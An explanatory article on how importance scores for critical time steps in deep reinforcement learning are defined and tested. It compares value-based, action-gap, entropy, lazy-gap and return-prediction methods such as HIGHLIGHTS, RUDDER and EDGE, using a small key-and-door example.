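# Critical time steps in deep reinforcement learning: how importance scores are computed and tested

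## What a critical time step is

In explainable reinforcement learning, a critical time step is a moment in an agent's run that mattered more than most others to the reward the agent ended up with. Several methods, applied after training, give each time step an importance score and present the highest-scoring steps as an explanation of why the agent succeeded or failed. Researchers disagree on what the score should measure, so a step can be critical under one method but not under another.

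### Agents, returns and values

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course Spinning Up describes the basic loop. At every step, the agent receives a full or partial observation of the world's state and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the current state is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and samples from them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and a person can't tell from the network's weights why the agent chose a particular action.

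An episode is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of the agent's task, from start to end. Its return is the total reward. Many tasks discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ somewhat below 1. Some tasks give a reward at every step and others only at the end. *EDGE*, a 2021 method by Guo, Wu and colleagues for finding critical steps, therefore takes the last reward as the result in games such as Atari Pong, and the sum of all rewards in tasks that give them throughout. When the only reward comes at the end, it doesn't show which earlier step led to it. Importance scores are an attempt to identify that step.

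Two functions describe how promising a situation is, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. The value function V(s) is the return expected from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

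A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which, as Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, explains, is positive when an action promises more than the agent can generally expect from that state. Under a deterministic policy V(s) is simply the Q-value of the action the policy picks. The agent's own action then always has an advantage of zero, and the advantage of any other action is the expected gain or loss from departing from the policy once.

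The target agent is the agent whose behaviour needs explaining. Saulières separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy itself has a readable form such as a set of rules, from post-hoc explanations, which come after training and do not require a readable policy. Critical time steps are post-hoc explanations because the target agent has finished learning and its policy stays fixed. Some of the methods train another network to study the agent, but this does not change the agent itself.

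### Explaining an action and explaining a result

Much of the work on explaining such agents concerns single actions. Feature saliency methods score each part of an observation, often the pixels of an image, by how much it influences the agent's next action. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) formally defines an explainer that takes a state with d features and returns K × d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pair of a feature and one of the K possible actions. When the state is an image, the numbers for one action can be laid over it to highlight the pixels that lead the agent to choose that action. An explanation by time steps instead gives T numbers for an episode of T steps, scoring how important each step is to the return.

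Guo and colleagues made this distinction in 2021, arguing that explaining individual actions does not help a developer find out why an agent lost. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that learns where an agent's actions can be randomised without harming its performance, divides the literature in the same way, into work linking observations to actions and work linking states to the final reward. The first group is much larger. In a review of more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the cutoff, Saulières counts 54 works on feature importance and 13 that explain a whole sequence of behaviour, of which only four look for the sequence's most important elements. Four is an undercount, since the list omits *StateMask*.

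Some saliency methods also have a time dimension, so they can be confused with methods for finding critical time steps. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) argue that most saliency methods measure correlation rather than causation, and they add a "temporal importance" score. This score measures how the past affects the agent's current action. In their example of an agent that waters a crop, it captures effects such as that of today's humidity on tomorrow's irrigation. The score does not take into account the harvest, which is what the agent is ultimately rewarded for.

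### Four senses of "critical"

Even methods that look past the single action use the term "critical" inconsistently. Saulières lists eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and notes that their definitions vary. Four senses of the term recur in the wider literature.

A state may count as critical because it is good. Guo and colleagues describe picking the steps with the highest value or Q network outputs as the most straightforward approach. Cheng and colleagues also find this natural, since V(s) measures how good a state is in terms of expected total reward, but they report that the value function does not always reflect how much a state matters to the final reward. For example, a Pong player is in an excellent position once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, but nothing the player does with its own paddle can then change the outcome of the point.

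Other authors call a state critical only if the choice of action matters there. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define a critical state as one where the choice has a large impact on the episode's accumulated rewards. They mention the gap between the policy network's highest and lowest action scores as a way to detect such states. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses, as its title indicates, the spread of expected return across actions. A remark by Wang and colleagues about crop pests shows how much this can differ from how good a state is. Pests affect the yield but not how much water the agent should use. They lower the Q-values of all the actions together, so the state gets worse but the choice matters no more than before.

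It makes a difference which alternative actions go into the comparison. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, study robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, and ask how much harm a small error could do. Their score is

C(s) = max over δ of Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a),

where a is the demonstrator's action, δ is any deviation within a fixed budget, and Q̄ is an action value that rises as failure becomes more likely. In a task where a robot arm picks up a hammer, this score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before any contact. Scores that compare all possible actions, by variance or by the gap between the best action and the average, missed that phase and peaked later, during contact. The comparison comes from a single plotted demonstration, and the view that alignment is the truly critical phase is the authors' reading of the task. Still,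 it shows two scores with the same informal description ("the action matters here") marking different moments.

Some recent work uses a proxy for this sense. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a fixed robot policy and uses their variance in the policy's internal representation as the measure of the state's criticality. Candidates tend to cluster while the arm moves through free space and to scatter before a grasp. But they can also scatter where every option is fine, or cluster around a wrong action. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a state critical if adjusting the policy there would bring a larger gain in performance. By that definition, criticality depends on the policy's faults. In the paper's key-and-door task, one state becomes critical because the initial policy, a language model, is imperfect.

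A step may instead count as critical because it predicts the outcome. *EDGE* fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward and derives the importance of each step from that model. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies a related approach to hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock. It contrasts patients who recovered with those who did not, and scores each time step from its nearest neighbours in the two groups. It compares only patients with a similar initial risk, so that the score does not merely separate sicker patients from healthier ones. Even with this precaution, a step can predict the outcome without influencing it. For example, a reading taken late in a patient's decline may predict death very well even though no treatment at that hour could have prevented it.

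In the remaining, experimental sense, a step is critical if changing it changes the outcome. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an agent playing Pong can move at random for a few steps with little consequence while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but doing so just as the ball reaches its own paddle will probably lose the point. *CARL* (2025) applied the idea to an agent that answers questions by searching for and reading documents. It took 294 states from 70 tasks and resampled the action in each. This had almost no effect on the outcome in over half of the states, while in around 10% the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. States with high-criticality actions also had higher entropy, meaning that the agent was less certain what to do. This lends some support to proxies like the one in *DiVeR*.

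In principle, Q-values and experiments that change the agent's action should give the same answer about whether a choice matters. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the usual policy, so an exact Q would predict the average result of any experiment that changes a single step. In practice, a network only approximates Q. Q-learning also estimates the Q-function of the optimal policy, which may differ from that of the policy the agent follows. Finally, an experiment can change several steps of an episode together, and the Q-values of the individual steps do not predict the combined effect.

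### A key, a door and five steps

A small invented task illustrates these differences. An agent has five steps to get through a locked door and can choose between two actions at each step. Its policy is deterministic and there is no discounting. Its only reward comes at the end, and is 1 if it has passed the door and 0 otherwise. In the episode to be explained, the agent takes a key at step 2, opens the door at step 4 and receives a reward of 1.

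| Step | Situation | The policy's action | The other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Works | Works equally well |
| 2 | Key within reach | Takes the key | Leaves the key |
| 3 | Key in hand | Works | Works equally well |
| 3 | No key, but still within reach | Takes the key | Leaves the key for good |
| 4 | At the door, key in hand | Opens the door | Fails |
| 4 | At the door, no key | Fails | Fails |
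| 5 | Door open | Works | Works equally well |

The replacement action is the action substituted for the agent's own to test a step. With only two actions, the replacement is always the other one. The second row for step 3 describes a situation that never occurs in the recorded episode. That row matters because the policy can react to a replacement. An agent that misses the key at step 2 can still reach it at step 3, and its policy would take it then.

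### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people would probably name taking the key and opening the door as the steps that mattered in this episode. An explanation that marks those two steps has plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. Faithfulness, which Guo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues call fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what actually determines the agent's return. Whether marking the key is faithful is debatable, because the agent has a second chance at step 3.

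Published evaluations test either plausibility or faithfulness. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) reports that its detector gives high values to states that people had annotated as critical and low values to the rest. This result is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the agent's return depends on the states the annotators chose. A trained agent may win or lose in ways that no annotator anticipated. The resampling in *CARL* needs no annotators and directly measures whether the outcome changes.

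When a method explains an agent through a second, predictive model, its importance scores must reflect what that model has learned, and the model must reflect what determines the agent's return. Attention weights, a common source of importance scores for sequences, can be misleading even when the model's predictions are accurate. Guo and colleagues cite research in which the weights did not reflect what the prediction model had learned.

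### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on what an investigator has access to. The least demanding methods need only recorded episodes. *EDGE* uses the states, actions and rewards from these episodes and does not need access to the policy network or the value function. The work on septic shock has to rely on patient records alone, because nobody can rerun a patient's treatment to see what another decision would have done.

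Other scores require the policy. *DiVeR* samples new candidate actions from it but needs no further runs in the environment. Scores built on V or Q need a value function, which only some training methods produce, and they depend on its quality. Ciftci and colleagues point out that a variance or an average over all actions requires an accurate Q everywhere, including for actions the agent would never take. Their own score needs reliable estimates only near the actions in question, but it requires additional training in which an adversary disturbs the robot's actions over many runs.

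Experiments on the agent's actions require an environment. *StateMask* assumes no access to the value function or the policy network's internals, but it must be able to query the policy for actions and play new episodes. Comparing several actions from the same state also requires a way to return to that state. In a deterministic task such as the key and the door, replaying the recorded actions from the start is enough. If the task involves chance, the investigator needs a simulator that can save and restore states.

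## Scores read from the value function and the policy

Many training algorithms learn a value function or a Q-function alongside the policy, and the policy network outputs a number for every action. The importance scores that take the least computation are short formulas that use these numbers. They require no new model or further episodes, so anyone with the agent's networks can score a recorded episode immediately.

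### The value of the state

The simplest score is the value function itself:

I(s) = V(s).

In the key-and-door task, the agent always gets through the door, so V is 1 at all five steps and they all get the same score. Discounting breaks the tie but does not give a useful ranking. With γ = 0.9, V rises from 0.66 at step 1 through 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 to 1 at step 5, so the step nearest the reward gets the highest score, even though both actions work equally well there.

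The same arithmetic explains why V separates neighbouring steps poorly in longer tasks. When a step brings no reward, V(s) equals γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, the two differ by 1%. Cheng and colleagues think this is why value-based scores did worse than their method in the strategy game StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, though they did not test the explanation separately. V can still jump when chance or an opponent changes the agent's prospects, but the agent's action may not have caused the change. V also includes any extra reward that designers add to speed up training.

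### The gap between the best and the worst action

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used a score that depends on the choice of action:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s,a) − min over a of Q(s,a).

This gap was used to decide when to give advice, not to explain an agent's behavior. A trained agent advises one that is still learning, but can do so only a limited number of times. The trained agent saves its advice for states with a large gap between action values, because a wrong action does the most harm there.

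In the key-and-door task, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Opening the door at step 4 leads to a return of 1, and the other action leads to a return of 0. Taking the key at step 2 scores 0 because the agent could still take it at step 3. Step 3 would have a gap of 1 if the agent reached it without the key, but that doesn't happen in the recorded episode. The gap therefore identifies steps where the agent could not have recovered from a single mistake, but it can miss something that every successful run requires, such as having the key.

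*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the same gap to choose video clips that summarise an agent's behaviour. The user sets a budget of k clips, the length of each clip and the number of steps it shows after the important state. The algorithm then runs the agent and computes the gap at each step. Once it has k clips, it replaces the one with the smallest gap only when a new state has a larger gap. Each clip also includes the steps leading up to the important state, to show how the situation arose. A minimum spacing between chosen states stops the summary from filling with overlapping clips of the same moment.

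Spacing does not help when the same kind of moment recurs in different runs. Every run of the key-and-door task is identical, so a budget of two clips would produce two clips of the door opening. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, is meant to avoid this. It compares a new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state's clip only if the new gap is larger. A second door opening has the same gap as the first, so the variant leaves it out and keeps the other clip, even if that clip's gap is smaller. The summary depends on how the user chooses to measure distance between states.

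HIGHLIGHTS summarises a policy over many runs, whereas a critical time step belongs to one episode. To explain a single episode, an investigator can rank its steps by the same gap. The context around each state still matters to people watching the result. A clip of step 4 with one step on either side would show the agent arriving with a key, but not where the key came from.

### Best minus average, and low entropy

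Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to show people the few situations in which a robot's policy treats the choice of action as crucial, to help them judge how far to trust it. If a Q-function is available, they call a state critical when

max over a of Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions, the sum runs over all of them, and t is a threshold. The left-hand side is the expected loss from acting at random once instead of choosing the best action.

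Replacing the minimum with the mean can change the ranking when there are more than two actions. Suppose a state has six actions, and five lead to a return of 1 and one to a return of 0. Max minus min is 1, but max minus mean is 1/6, because a random action would usually lead to a return of 1. If five of the six actions lead to 0 instead, max minus min is still 1, but max minus mean rises to 5/6. With two actions, max minus mean is half of max minus min, so step 4 of the key-and-door task scores 0.5 and the other steps score 0.

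Huang and colleagues also give a rule that needs only the policy. A state is critical when

H(π(·|s)) < t,

where π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions and H is its entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when it picks all of them equally often. Low entropy therefore means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions.

The entropy rule works directly with continuous actions such as steering angles. The Q-based rule requires a finite list of actions, so Huang and colleagues divided the steering range in their driving task into 200 parts. This is practical for a single steering angle but not for actions with many dimensions. The humanoid runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass, one of the games Cheng and colleagues used, has 17 continuous action dimensions, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ combinations.

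Even so, Huang and colleagues found the Q-based rule more reliable in practice, because a policy trained to be random can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. They give the example of action clipping, where the environment sets any command beyond a limit to that limit. A policy can then spread its probability over many commands that all have the same effect, so its entropy is high even when steering hard is essential.

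For the driving task, they replaced the fixed threshold with a ranking. They recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10% and sorted these into ten clusters by the activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then showed people the most critical state from each cluster. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, this method prevents repetition, but it measures similarity using the network's own representation.

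The weaker of the two driving policies treated at least two situations as critical that the authors judged not to be. Such a false positive helps someone deciding whether to trust the car, because it is evidence that the policy has misunderstood the task, but it distracts someone trying to find out why a particular drive ended in a crash.

### The lazy gap

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, approach the problem by asking when an agent needs to act at all. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. The authors add one extra action to it, the lazy action, which leaves the choice to a fixed default policy. Every other action incurs a penalty η. An agent trained on this altered task learns to take control only where doing so is worth the penalty. The measure of what control is worth is the lazy gap,

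G(s) = max over a of Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a)], with a drawn from the default policy.

Jacq and colleagues prove that an optimal agent takes control exactly where G(s) is larger than η. The Q in this formula includes the penalties the agent will incur later in the episode.

The penalty is informative only within a certain range, because the agent always takes control when the penalty is too small and never does when it is too large. The upper limit is the largest lazy gap in any state, computed from the Q-values of the default policy. In the key-and-door task with a default policy that acts at random, this limit is 0.5.

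With η = 0.2 in that task, the lazy gap at step 4 is 0.5, so the agent takes control and opens the door. At step 2 the gap is 0.1. If the agent leaves the key, it can still succeed, but it must then take control at step 3 and incur the 0.2 penalty. The expected reduction in later penalties makes the gap at step 2 positive, but the gap is smaller than the penalty for taking control, so the agent lets the random policy decide. If that policy leaves the key, the gap at step 3 is 0.4, and the agent takes control.

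| Step | V | Max − min Q | Max − mean Q | Policy entropy | Lazy gap (η = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lazy gaps in the table come from a new agent trained with the penalty, while the other scores describe the target agent. An investigator can also compute the gap from the target agent's own Q-values. With a random default policy, this gives the same result as Huang and colleagues' max minus mean. If the default is an existing but imperfect policy, the gap shows where that policy falls short. If the default is the target agent's own policy, every gap in the key-and-door task is zero, because that policy is already optimal.

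On Atari games, Jacq and colleagues' agents came close to the scores of DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and sometimes beat them, even when the default was to act uniformly at random. The agents did this while taking control in only a limited subset of states, which is good evidence that many steps in those games do not need a skilled decision. A separately trained target agent may not depend on the same steps, since it may play the game differently. Jacq and colleagues distinguish their kind of interpretability from explanation, which they say would have to answer "why" questions.

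### Errors in learned Q-values

The numbers in the table are calculated as if the Q-values were exact. A trained agent rarely takes the action it considers worst, so its network has been trained on few examples of what happens afterwards. Max minus min depends directly on the estimate for that action, so Ciftci and colleagues' objection to averaging over all actions applies more strongly to this score.

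Random errors also make the gap too large. Suppose all six actions in a state are equally good, and the network's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 2.5σ and the mean of the six by about 1.3σ. The state will therefore get a positive score even though the agent's choice doesn't matter. Subtracting the mean instead of the lowest estimate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the network is less accurate in unfamiliar states, those states will tend to look critical.

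Training does not necessarily correct these errors, because many of them have little effect on the agent's performance. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) analyses tasks with two actions and an estimated Q-function. When the gap between the two actions' values is small, the agent is more likely to choose the wrong one, but it also loses little by doing so. When the gap is used to explain the agent's behaviour, the order of steps with small gaps may therefore be mostly noise. A large gap is more believable, provided that the estimate for the worst action is reasonable.

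The training rule can also change the gaps between Q-values. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) studies rules that widen these gaps while keeping an optimal action optimal. One rule updates a Q-value only when the update would affect which action the agent prefers, and it may converge to any of many Q-functions. Two agents that behave identically could therefore receive different importance scores.

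The definition of Q also varies. Huang and colleagues define it assuming that the agent takes the best available action at every later step, rather than the action its policy would choose. The two definitions agree in the key-and-door task, where the policy is optimal. But if an agent regularly mishandles the situation that follows a mistake, Huang and colleagues' definition can make the mistake look recoverable when that agent would not recover from it.

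### When every state looks critical

The entropy rule fails on the key-and-door agent for a simple reason. Its policy is deterministic, so the entropy is zero at every step and falls below any positive threshold. All five steps count as critical. Huang and colleagues warn that training for reward alone can produce policies like this, and they therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can afford to. The agent maximises the expected sum of

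γᵗ [r + α H(π(·|s))],

where α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. A policy trained this way acts randomly where the choice has little effect on the return and deliberately where it has a large one.

With a small α, an agent trained on the key-and-door task would choose at random at steps 1, 3 and 5 and almost always open the door at step 4. At step 2 it would take the key two times out of three. Taking the key then lets it act at random at step 3 and collect the entropy bonus, whereas without the key it would have to use step 3 to pick it up. The entropies at steps 1 to 5, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 0.64, 0.69, almost 0, and 0.69, so the door step now stands out clearly and the key step very slightly.

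But an agent trained with an entropy bonus is a different agent from the one in the recorded episode. If the target agent was trained without the bonus, adding it afterwards changes the behaviour that needs explaining. Scores based on Q avoid this problem because they single out step 4 even though the policy is deterministic.

Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, used Huang and colleagues' max-minus-mean formula but replaced the Q-values with logits, the unnormalised outputs that the policy network converts into probabilities. Their agents represent nations or other decision-makers in a simple model of atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each simulated year, an agent chooses between taking no special action, halving economic growth, making renewable energy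 cheaper, or combining the last two. Because the policy can become nearly deterministic too early and make almost every state look critical, they added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 during training.

They also avoided a fixed cut-off, which they considered arbitrary, and plotted the full range of logit differences across 1,000 simulated episodes. However, they suggest that a difference above 0.5 could count as critical. This is a low threshold, because if the other three actions have equal logits, a difference of 0.5 means that the agent picks the highest-logit action about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

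In one experiment, two agents with the same goal both had large logit differences early in the episode. Towards the end, the difference stayed high for one agent but fell for the other, even though the second agent kept choosing the same action. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the score represents a policy's uncertainty poorly, and they question whether plots of it make the model more explainable. They checked whether the plots fitted the agents' behaviour logically, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. They also did not compare agents trained with and without the bonus, so although the bonus is a reasonable precaution, the study does not measure how much it helped.

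Later work still uses these scores but defines them more loosely. In 2025, Gross and Spieker offered their gap between action scores as one way to label states before studying which neurons in the policy network are active together. They credit the measure to Torrey and Taylor and to Huang and colleagues, although Huang and colleagues subtract the mean. The gap is an amount of reward if the policy network outputs Q-values, but if it outputs logits, the gap measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, which may have little to do with how much reward is at stake.

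*CARL* and *DiVeR* link randomness with critical states, whereas under Huang and colleagues' rule, a high-entropy state is not critical. An agent may act unpredictably because several actions are equally good, or because it has not learned which one is best. Maximum-entropy training is designed to make the first explanation the usual one. For an agent trained in another way, entropy alone cannot show which explanation applies, so the same value could support calling the state critical or not critical.

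### What StateMask's "Value-max" baseline measures

Loose definitions have also affected how researchers compare methods. Cheng and colleagues tested *StateMask* against a baseline called Value-max, citing HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues as its sources. They describe Value-max as scoring a state by V(s), and confirm in their supplement that they only extracted the state value from the value function. But HIGHLIGHTS uses max Q minus min Q, and Huang and colleagues use max Q minus mean Q or the policy's entropy.

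Cheng and colleagues also say that they took the absolute value of the baselines' scores to match the meaning of their own, which takes the baseline even further from its sources. This would not change an action gap, which is never negative, but V can be negative in games where a loss earns −1, such as You-Shall-Not-Pass. A position that is almost certainly lost would then rank as high as one that is almost certainly won.

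The LazyMDP baseline in the same comparison is a better stand-in for Huang and colleagues' score. It uses max Q minus an expected Q, which equals max minus mean if the expectation is over uniformly random actions. The printed formula does not specify the distribution, though Cheng and colleagues say they consulted a *Lazy-MDPs* author before implementing it. The distribution matters because, if the expectation were over the target agent's own actions, the gap would be zero wherever a deterministic agent already takes the action with the highest Q-value.

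The two baselines can give very different results. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a Pong agent at 10% of its time steps, choosing the steps by Value-max lowered its winning rate by 0.4 percentage points, while choosing them by the lazy gap lowered it by about 36. Value-max did slightly better than the lazy gap in Connect 4 and StarCraft II. The Pong result is evidence against ranking steps by V, but it is not evidence against HIGHLIGHTS, because the comparison does not include its max-minus-min score.

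## Scores from models that predict the return

An investigator who has only recordings of an agent's runs can train a new model that takes an episode as input and predicts its return, then examine which time steps the prediction depends on. Saulières uses the term "model-agnostic" for methods that, like this one, treat the agent as a black box.

This works only if the returns vary. The agent in the key-and-door task always earns 1, so a model can predict its return perfectly without any information about the episode, and no step will seem important. Suppose instead that at every step, the other action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.2. The agent has two chances to take the key and gets it with probability 0.96. With the key, it opens the door with probability 0.8, so 76.8% of episodes succeed. The episode to be explained stays the same.

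### Gradients and attention weights

The simplest approach uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary of them. After training, gradient saliency measures how strongly the predicted return ŷ responds to a small change in the input at each step:

I(t) = ‖∂ŷ/∂x_t‖,

where x_t holds the state and action at step t. Guo and colleagues built several baselines for EDGE in this way. Besides the plain gradient, they used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages it over copies of the input with added noise. They then compared EDGE with whichever version had done best.

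A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but many changes that matter in an episode are large. For example, an agent either has the key or doesn't, and a network can give very different predictions for the two cases while its gradient is close to zero in both. Integrated gradients cover the inputs between the two cases, but those inputs, such as half a key, never occur in an episode. *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for explaining agents in security tasks, also cites research in which saliency vanished over long sequences.

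Other models have importance scores built in. Attention networks and rationale nets both have the form

ŷ = g(θ(x) ⊙ x).

The network θ gives every step a weight, and the network g predicts the return from the steps' inputs multiplied by their weights (⊙). In a rationale net, the weights select a subset of the steps.

These weights can be misleading as importance scores because g can undo them. If θ gives the key step a weight of 0.1, g can multiply that input by ten. θ also takes the episode as input before it sets the weights, so it can use them to pass information to g. For instance, it can give step 1 a high weight whenever the door opens later. The prediction then depends on whether the door opens, even though step 1 has the high weight.

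### Changes in the predicted return

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced a method for training agents when the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, predicts the episode's return again at every step. The method then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward. The same numbers can serve as importance scores:

I(t) = ĝ(t) − ĝ(t−1),

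where ĝ(t) is the return predicted from the first t steps. If the predictions start from zero, the changes add up to the final prediction, so the method divides the whole return among the steps.

The table shows what a perfect predictor would produce for the key-and-door agent with slipping controls. In the second episode, the agent takes the key but fails to open the door.

| Step | Prediction, door opens | Change | Prediction, door stays shut | Change |
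|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | – | 0.768 | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.032 | 0.8 | +0.032 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction of 0.768 at step 1 is the agent's general success rate, so it doesn't measure that step's importance. Taking the key gets a small positive score in both episodes. *RUDDER* presents it as an advantage that useful actions receive credit even when the return is low, because the negative scores go to the actions that caused the low return.

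These changes are closely related to the advantage. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, a perfect predictor gives

ĝ(t) − ĝ(t−1) = [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})].

The first bracket is the advantage of the agent's action. The second is the effect of anything outside the agent's control between one step and the next, such as chance or an opponent's move. Both use the values of the policy that produced the recordings.

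For a deterministic agent, the first bracket is always zero. With perfect predictions, the method would therefore mark an opponent's mistake in Pong but none of the agent's reliable shots. The key-and-door agent's actions receive credit in the table only because the slips make its behaviour random.

The LSTM needs varied returns to learn from, so in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) it starts learning only after more than 256 episodes are stored, with at least two different returns among them. This implementation also rescales the changes in predicted return and disables the LSTM's forget gate so that the network cannot discard what it has stored. *RUDDER* lists very long episodes among the method's limitations.

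### How EDGE works

Guo and colleagues moved the importance weights from the model's input to its last layer, where they multiply the final features directly, so that the model could not bypass them when predicting the return.

EDGE first joins the state and action of each step into one vector and passes the vectors through a recurrent network. The output for step t is an embedding h_t, a list of numbers that represents the step and the steps before it. Another small network turns the last embedding, h_T, into an embedding e for the whole episode.

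The next part of the model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats a function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. EDGE uses the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′)),

where Θ is a learned matrix that sets how much each kind of difference counts. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart.

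EDGE adds two such processes together:

f = α_t f_t + α_e f_e.

The subscripts stand for "time step" and "episode", and the two α's are learned. The function f_t compares step embeddings, so similar steps get similar values even in different episodes. Likewise, f_e compares episode embeddings, so similar episodes get similar values. The covariance between any two steps is α_t²k_t + α_e²k_e. Guo and colleagues credit EDGE's results to this combination, because attention networks and rationale nets process each episode separately.

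The Gaussian process gives one number, F_t, for each step of an episode. A linear regression turns these into the predicted return:

y = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_T F_T + ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise. The weight w_t is the importance score of step t. If the result falls into classes, such as a win or a loss, the model uses a softmax instead and learns a separate set of weights for each class.

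This design has a weakness that the formula for f makes visible. Every step in an episode shares the same embedding e, so f_e adds the same amount to each F_t. The prediction is therefore

ŷ = α_t Σ w_t f_t + α_e f_e Σ w_t.

Since e comes from the last embedding, it can contain information about the end of the game, and f_e may predict the return well by itself. The prediction then depends mainly on the sum of the weights, and the data do little to determine how that sum is divided among the steps. Neighbouring steps cause a similar problem because their embeddings are often alike, so weight can shift between them with little effect on the prediction.

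EDGE's Gaussian process gives a distribution for f, but training produces only a single estimate of each weight w_t, so EDGE does not show how uncertain the weights are. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a Bayesian treatment of the weights as future work.

### Training EDGE

A Gaussian process needs the covariance between every pair of data points. For 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, the covariance matrix has 200,000 rows and 40 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of rows.

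EDGE avoids this with M inducing points, a small set of learned reference points in the space of embeddings. If u contains the function's values at these points, its expected values at the recorded steps are

K_XZ K_ZZ⁻¹ u,

where K_XZ holds the covariances between the recorded steps and the inducing points, and K_ZZ those among the inducing points. Only K_ZZ has to be inverted, and it has just M rows.

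The model must also find a distribution for u that fits the observed returns. EDGE approximates it with a normal distribution q(u) and adjusts all the model's parameters together to maximise

E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)].

The first term rises when the model makes the observed returns more probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes q(u) for differing from p(u), the distribution assumed before observing any data. The expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability of the observed returns. When the result is a class rather than a number, the first term has no closed form, so EDGE estimates it by drawing samples of f.

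Researchers disagree about how much computation EDGE needs. Guo and colleagues report a small training overhead compared with the other methods. Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had worked on EDGE, later wrote that it needs an independent model for each new trajectory. But the 2021 design fits one model to a whole set of episodes, and Cheng and colleagues' own summary also describes EDGE as fitting a model offline to a collected set. They also object, more convincingly, that the approximation has limited capacity, works poorly on long episodes, and adds its own error in predicting the reward.

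### One weight for each position

EDGE's main version uses the same set of weights for every episode, so w₅₇ always applies to step 57. This makes sense only if step 57 plays much the same role each time. It might in a factory process with fixed stages, but in Pong the agent could be hitting the ball at step 57 of one game and waiting for it at step 57 of another. Games also differ in length, so a step near the end of a short game can get the same weight as one in the middle of a long game.

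The assumption can hold approximately when an agent's episodes are similar. Guo and colleagues note that an agent's games usually start from similar states and follow the same policy. They used the constant weights in their main fidelity comparison, where EDGE did better than every baseline in all three games. So the weights carry some information about these agents, but the result may not extend to agents whose episodes vary more.

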